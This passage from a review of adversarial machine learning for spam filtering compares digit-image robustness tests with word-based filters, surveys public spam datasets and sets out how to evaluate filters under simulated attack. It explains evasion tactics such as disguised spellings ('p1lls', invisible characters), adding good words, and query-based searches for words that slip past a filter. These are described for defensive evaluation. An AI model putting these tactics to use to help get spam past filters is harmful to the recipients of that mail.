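Here w·x is the score before any deletion and y is the correct label, +1 or −1. The second term measures how much the score varies from copy to copy. It penalises large weights, but only for features present in the example.

The penalty favours even weights, though less strongly than FDROP does. "Order cheap pills" scores 4.0 both with the original weights of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0 and with three equal weights of 1.33. If half the features disappear on average, q/(1 − q) is 1, and the second term is 6.5 for the original weights and 5.3 for the equal ones.

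Van der Maaten and colleagues also argue for using random deletion on text. A document often lacks some of the words expected from its topic, for example because the author chose synonyms. On Amazon reviews, training with random deletion reduced errors in telling positive from negative reviews by up to 22%. The best results came from deleting 80% to 90% of the features during training.

However, the researchers deleted features from the test data only in the digit experiment and left the test reviews intact. They measured a benefit for ordinary text and damaged digits, but didn't test damaged text. They also tuned the training settings to each share of missing pixels, as Globerson and Roweis had done. A filter's designer couldn't do this.

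### Where the comparison breaks down

Writing "p1lls" hides the word from a spam filter but not from the reader, whereas blackening a pixel in an image hides it from a person too. Globerson and Roweis's altered five now looks like a three, so a classifier that labels it a three is arguably right. Digit tests therefore need a limit on the number of deletions to keep the image readable. A spammer can put an invisible character into every word that signals spam, and the reader still gets the entire message, so readability in spam depends more on the type of disguise than on the number of words disguised.

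Neighbouring pixels can also stand in for a missing one, which is how Dekel and colleagues explained their better results on digits. In a bag of words, "pills" has no such neighbours. Other words may carry related evidence, but the filter has to learn those connections from the training mail.

Spammers can replace "pills" with "tablets", but pixels have no synonyms. The nearest equivalent is perhaps shifting the whole digit slightly, which changes many pixels but not what the digit means. The deletion tests don't include such shifts. Spammers can also always invent a spelling that isn't in the filter's vocabulary, whereas an image can't contain a pixel outside its 784-pixel grid.

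Pixels also differ from words in that their brightness can change by a small amount, such as a hundredth, while a word is either in the message or not. This causes little trouble when attacking a linear filter, because the attack only has to rank the words by weight. For other filters, Biggio and colleagues suggest comparing the possible single changes and choosing the one closest to the direction in which the score falls fastest. This is much harder with today's language models. The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods based on such directions work less well on text and that there are too many possible texts to explore.

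An attacker also has to turn the altered features back into a real object. Any grid of brightness values within the allowed range is an image, and when a filter's features are individual words, a spammer can easily match the altered features by adding or disguising words. But some filters use overlapping sequences of characters or words, and changing one sequence usually changes others, so the features that would evade the filter may not correspond to any possible message.

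Finally, nobody in these experiments profits from a misread digit. The choice of 9 as the malicious class and 8 as the legitimate one is arbitrary, and mistaking an 8 for a 9 is no worse than the reverse. In spam filtering, by contrast, the spammer weighs the effort of a change against the chance of a sale, and a false positive does more harm than a false negative. A digit test can measure how many errors a given amount of change causes, but the researcher has to decide what amount is realistic. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* points out that in spam filtering the number of changed features is often simply the number of words the spammer modified.

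### What a good result on MNIST is worth

Much of the later work on MNIST concerns neural networks and small changes to every pixel. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues trained networks on images that an attack program altered throughout training. This resembles Li and Vorobeychik's RAD, which adds successful attacks to the training mail. Under the strongest attacks they tried, the best MNIST network classified more than 89% of the images correctly. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, classified 46% correctly.

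Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that the MNIST figure is due in large part to the images themselves. The usual attack may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), but nearly all MNIST pixels are already either black or white. If a program rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image, a black pixel that the attacker raised to 0.3 goes back to 0, and a white one lowered to 0.7 goes back to 1. This rounding protected a network almost as well as Madry and colleagues' training. Rounding doesn't help a spam filter whose features record whether a word is present, because those features are already 0 or 1.

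Schott and colleagues also tested limiting the number of altered pixels instead of the change in each one. Under this limit, the specially trained network, which was the most successful defence on MNIST at the time, was as easy to mislead as a network with no defence. This result matters most for spam because altering a few pixels corresponds to changing a few words.

To find such changes, they used an attack that needs only the classifier's output labels. It turns random pixels black or white until the classifier mislabels the digit, then goes through the changed pixels one at a time, restoring each if the digit stays mislabelled. This resembles the first step of Lowd and Meek's method for getting spam past a filter with nearly the fewest changes possible, but it omits the second step, on which their guarantee depends.

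Schott and colleagues' classifier learns a separate model of how each digit can look and chooses the digit whose model best fits the image. Naive Bayes works on the same principle. The new classifier resisted all three kinds of change well, and most of the altered images it misclassified had begun to look ambiguous to people too. But its ranking against Madry and colleagues' network depended on an arbitrary limit on how much each pixel could change. At a limit of 0.3, the network did better than the version of the new classifier that rounds pixels, but at 0.35 the order would have been reversed.

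The limit of 0.3 has become a convention. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) uses it because earlier studies did, and uses MNIST because a reasonably robust classifier is attainable on that dataset. That makes MNIST convenient for trying out an idea, but also a lenient test.

Direct comparisons confirm that MNIST is easier to defend than CIFAR-10. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared the two datasets using three kinds of network. The networks trained on MNIST were more robust at every stage of training examined, except that one kind tied at the first stage. The network designs were the same for both datasets, so the difference did not come from a better defence.

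*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports a similar difference for 500 MNIST test images. It suggests that attacks have trouble finding changes that work because nearly every pixel is already close to black or white, so an attacker can change it substantially in only one direction. Words have the same restriction, since a spammer can only add an absent word or remove a present one. In this respect, MNIST resembles a bag of words more closely than ordinary photographs do.

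Rando and colleagues regard resistance to small, bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for a robust image classifier, and they consider even that problem largely unsolved. Such resistance is the wrong requirement for a spam filter. A digit test is relevant to disguised words only if it limits how many pixels change and lets the opponent choose which ones, as Dekel and colleagues did with targeted deletions.

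## What do spam datasets and simulated attacks leave out?

Tests on email use real messages, so they avoid many of the problems with handwritten digits. But because legitimate mail is private, researchers have only a few published collections to work with. Old mail also doesn't show how spammers would respond to a new filter, so researchers have to simulate those responses.

### The mail that researchers can share

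Many of the experiments on disguised and added words use one of these five collections:

| Collection | Released | Legitimate | Spam | Spam share | Source of the legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1999 | 2,788 | 1,813 | 39.4% | Staff at Hewlett-Packard |
| Ling-Spam | 2000 | 2,412 | 481 | 16.6% | A moderated linguistics mailing list |
| SpamAssassin | 2002 | 4,150 | 1,897 | 31.4% | Mostly public lists, newsletters and volunteers |
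| Enron-Spam | 2006 | 16,545 | 17,171 | 50.9% | Six employees of the energy company Enron |
| TREC 2007 | 2007 | 25,220 | 50,199 | 66.6% | One mail server, April to July 2007 |

Fawcett described two ways to share legitimate mail without exposing anyone's private messages. One is to publish measurements of the messages instead of their text, as in Spambase. The other is to use messages that were already public, like those in Ling-Spam.

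Spambase describes each email with 57 numbers. Of these, 48 give the percentage of the message's words that match a particular word, such as "free" or "business". Six give the percentage of characters that are a particular symbol, such as "!" or "$", and three measure runs of capital letters. The dataset doesn't include the emails' text, so a researcher can set the number for "free" to zero but can't misspell the word, or test a tokenizer or a spelling corrector. The words also depend on whose mail was collected. "George" and the area code 650 are signs of legitimate mail in Spambase because the mail came from people in California, one of them named George.

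Ling-Spam keeps the text of its messages, but all its legitimate mail comes from a linguistics mailing list, so a filter can do well on it by learning to recognize linguistics. The dataset may also exaggerate how well the good word attack works, because linguistics terms almost never appear in spam and so get unusually negative weights. Fawcett left open whether mailing lists are an adequate substitute for personal mail.

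Enron-Spam combines Enron employees' mail with spam from other people's mailboxes and from spam archives. A filter can therefore separate the two classes partly by learning who worked at Enron. That probably explains why most of the good words Tang and Li found in Enron mail were names. Those names would not help a spammer reach anyone outside Enron.

SpamAssassin's collection usefully keeps the full headers, but its mail comes from people who agreed to publish it, and they are not typical users. It also has 250 legitimate messages that its creators set apart because they resemble spam. A filter's false positive rate depends on whether researchers include them.

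TREC 2007 is the best of the five for testing adaptation, because the spam and the legitimate mail reached the same server and the order of arrival is known. However, many of the accounts were disused or existed only to attract spam, which means that nobody read the mail at many of the addresses the spam went to. The collection also covers only three months. It is now 19 years old and the other four are older, so researchers can't use any of them to test how a filter handles newer tricks, such as invisible tag characters, without adding those tricks themselves.

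The share of spam in the mail also affects the results. In the research collections that Fawcett discusses, it ranged from 16.6% to 88.2%. One user's daily share rose from 32% to 90% within a month. If a filter catches 95% of spam and blocks 1% of legitimate mail, about 5% of the messages it blocks are legitimate with Ling-Spam's mix, but only about 0.5% are with TREC 2007's. It is therefore safer to compare filters by the share of spam they miss and the share of legitimate mail they block than by accuracy or by the share of blocked mail that was spam.

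### What a sound test looks like

Other researchers could adapt the method Biggio and colleagues used to test spam filters on TREC 2007. They took the first 20,000 messages in order of arrival, trained the filters on the first 10,000 and tested them on the rest. A random split would have made the test easier, because spammers send many copies of the same message and some would have ended up in both halves. Spambase and Ling-Spam can't be split by time because, as Fawcett points out, their messages lack reliable dates.

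Before running the attack, Biggio and colleagues stated what the spammer wanted, knew and could do. They divided the spammer's knowledge into five parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the final weights and threshold, and any feedback from the filter. Their simulated spammer wanted to get as much spam as possible delivered, and used the white-box attack described earlier to change up to a fixed number of words in each message.

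They then raised that number step by step and plotted how well each filter detected spam. A small example shows why a curve is more useful than a single result. Suppose we test the five-word filter and the version with equal weights of 1.33 on four spam messages, "Order cheap pills", "Cheap pills", "Order pills" and "Order cheap".

| Words changed per message | Spam caught with original weights | Spam caught with equal weights |
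|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

The two filters look identical in tests with no attack or with three changes. Only tests with one or two changes show that equal weights make the spammer's job harder.

Biggio and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They compared eight filters, training an SVM and logistic regression with each of four vocabulary sizes (1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words). Without an attack, all eight performed about equally well. Under attack, logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best, however many changes the attack made. By 30 to 50 changes, depending on the filter, all the spam got through.

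I would change how they measured detection. They recorded the share of spam caught at every false positive rate from 0 to 10%, then used the area under the resulting curve. A perfect filter gets 0.1. A filter that catches 80% of spam at every rate gets 0.08, but so does one that catches nothing below a false positive rate of 1% and 89% above it. The second filter would be useless to anyone who can't accept losing 1% of legitimate mail. Measuring detection at one low rate fixed in advance, as Zhang and colleagues did at 1%, avoids this problem. It is also easy here, because the attack leaves legitimate mail unchanged, so the same threshold always gives the same false positive rate.

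Measuring a very low false positive rate requires a lot of legitimate mail. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages, so a rate of 0.1% is only two or three messages. Even if a filter blocked no legitimate messages, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.12% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

When a test includes a defence, the attacker also needs a chance to respond to it. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* uses the term "transparent-box" for an attacker who knows the defence as well as the model. Adapting an attack to the defence can make a large difference. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences, mostly for image classifiers, from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Attacks adapted to them got past seven.

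Several of the spam experiments don't meet this standard, including Kulal and colleagues' test of spelling correction and Dalvi and colleagues' test of the adversary-aware filter. They measure how well the defences work against a spammer who hasn't noticed them yet.

### From changed numbers to a real message

Biggio and colleagues changed only each message's feature vector, so they didn't have to write any altered emails. The survey calls this a feature-vector attack and contrasts it with an end-to-end attack, which produces something the attacker can use, such as an email.

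For a plain bag of words, setting features to zero is fairly close to disguising words in a real message, but the difference can still change the filter's decision. With the features for "cheap" and "pills" set to zero, "Order cheap pills" scores 0.5 and gets through. In a real message, the spammer might disguise both words, writing "pills" as "p-i-l-l-s", which the tokenizer splits into single letters. If the filter's vocabulary includes those letters, with a weight of 0.2 each, then "p", "i", "l" and "s" add 0.8. The real message scores 1.3, and the filter blocks it.

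With Spambase, the gap is wider because its features depend on each other. A researcher can simulate a disguised "business" by setting that word's number to zero, but a spammer who writes "bu$iness" also raises the number for "$", which is a sign of spam. Adding words also lowers the numbers for words already in the message. For example, adding 50 harmless words to a 50-word message that contains "free" once lowers the number for "free" from 2% to 1%. A simulated attack that changes one number at a time leaves out these side effects.

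The survey compares seven entries on spam filtering. Besides attacks from studies discussed earlier, it covers four others. Kuleshov and colleagues replaced words with similar ones, and Lei and colleagues paraphrased words and sentences. Sethi and Kantardzic queried filters to evade and copy them, while Muñoz González and colleagues poisoned the training data.

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Type of attack, according to the survey |
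|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Nelson and colleagues | Partial | End-to-end |
| Biggio and colleagues | Full | End-to-end |
| Brückner and colleagues | Partial | End-to-end |
| Kuleshov and colleagues | Partial | End-to-end |
| Lei and colleagues | Partial | End-to-end |
| Sethi and Kantardzic | Partial | Feature vector |
| Muñoz González and colleagues | Partial, with access to the training data | Feature vector |

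By this count, five of the seven produced real emails, which compares well with network intrusion, where eight of the nine attacks in the survey only changed feature vectors. But the survey seems too generous. It counts Biggio and colleagues' attack as end-to-end, although they explain that changing the feature vectors is enough to simulate it. Brückner and colleagues' label is also doubtful because their simulated spammer can change a feature by a fraction. The survey also rates the data in all seven entries as representative of current threats, even though Sethi and Kantardzic used Spambase, which was almost 20 years old when they published in 2018.

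Researchers who study phishing websites have raised the same problem. *SpacePhish* (2022) argues that altering only feature values in simulated attacks makes evaluations "of questionable value", because such attacks don't show what resources a real one would require.

Even a real email may fail to persuade anyone. Apruzzese, Conti and Wang ran two studies with 470 people on how they perceive phishing pages altered to evade detectors, which earlier research had mostly neglected. Spam collections can't answer the same question for email because they don't record whether anyone replied or bought anything. In a simulated attack, a spammer who gets a message through by adding 50 words counts as successful even if no one would read past the first line.

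### Do spammers attack filters this way?

The simulated attacks usually target one model that classifies the text of a message. A working mail service can also use the sender's reputation, a record of how much spam an address or domain has sent before. It can check links against blocklists, which limited how well Karlberger and colleagues' method of replacing words with synonyms worked against SpamAssassin. When enough recipients report a message, the service can also block the remaining copies, whatever words they contain.

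These signals are hard to study with the public collections. Spambase has no headers or links, and even when a collection keeps them, a researcher can rarely find out what reputation a sender had in 2007. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues argue more broadly in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger systems.

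*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detector, which has several layers that all combine machine learning with other techniques. The top layers stop attacks that depend on volume, including those that send many queries, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final verdict draws on several layers and isn't immediate, which would seriously hinder Lowd and Meek's searches because they require thousands of clear answers.

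They also looked for evidence of real attacks that use gradients, like the gradient-descent attack on handwritten digits. Such attacks normally require access to the model. They found no incident caused by such an attack in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. They also got data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

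I find this evidence suggestive but incomplete. An attacker who optimized a page against a model would have no reason to report it to a database. The company's samples were also ones that left the detector uncertain. A carefully optimized page might have made the detector confident that the page was safe, which would have kept it out of the sample. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion, still repeats that there is no concrete evidence of attackers doing so. It adds that the most practical attacks in that field are simple changes made without knowing the model or querying it.

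Whether spammers compute gradients matters less for word-based filters than the dispute suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can instead try random changes and keep the best one. Lowd and Meek's searches and Graham-Cumming's 2004 attack both found good words without using gradients.

The effort and money an attack takes are harder to determine, because researchers usually count queries or changed words instead. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise, so counting queries missed much of the work. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that four leading security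 conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

A worst-case test can still be useful because it can reveal a weakness before spammers find it. Biggio and colleagues recommend simulating attacks during design for this reason, and expect the resulting filters to last longer before they need repair. Fleshman and colleagues add that a filter that passes such a test also resists weaker attackers. When a filter fails, however, the test doesn't measure how often real spammers would succeed.

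*SpacePhish* calls worst-case scenarios "an exception—not the norm", and a defence against them can make a filter worse on ordinary mail. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much spam is altered. If a is that share, then

spam caught = a × (share of altered spam caught) + (1 − a) × (share of unaltered spam caught)

Biggio and colleagues' framework allows any value of a, but their spam test sets it to 1. Fleshman and colleagues' results on TREC 2007 show how much the value matters. Their ordinary filter caught 99.9% of unaltered spam and none of the spam with the four best good words added. The filter without negative weights caught 94.0% of both. The ordinary filter therefore catches more spam overall if spammers add those words to less than about 6% of their messages. On the 2006 mail, the break-even point is about 17%. Both figures overstate the case for the filter without negative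 weights, because they ignore the extra legitimate mail it blocks.

A mail provider could estimate *a* from its own traffic, but the estimate would soon be out of date. Spammers may leave their messages unpadded only because an easier trick still works, and a provider that blocks that trick gives them a reason to start padding.
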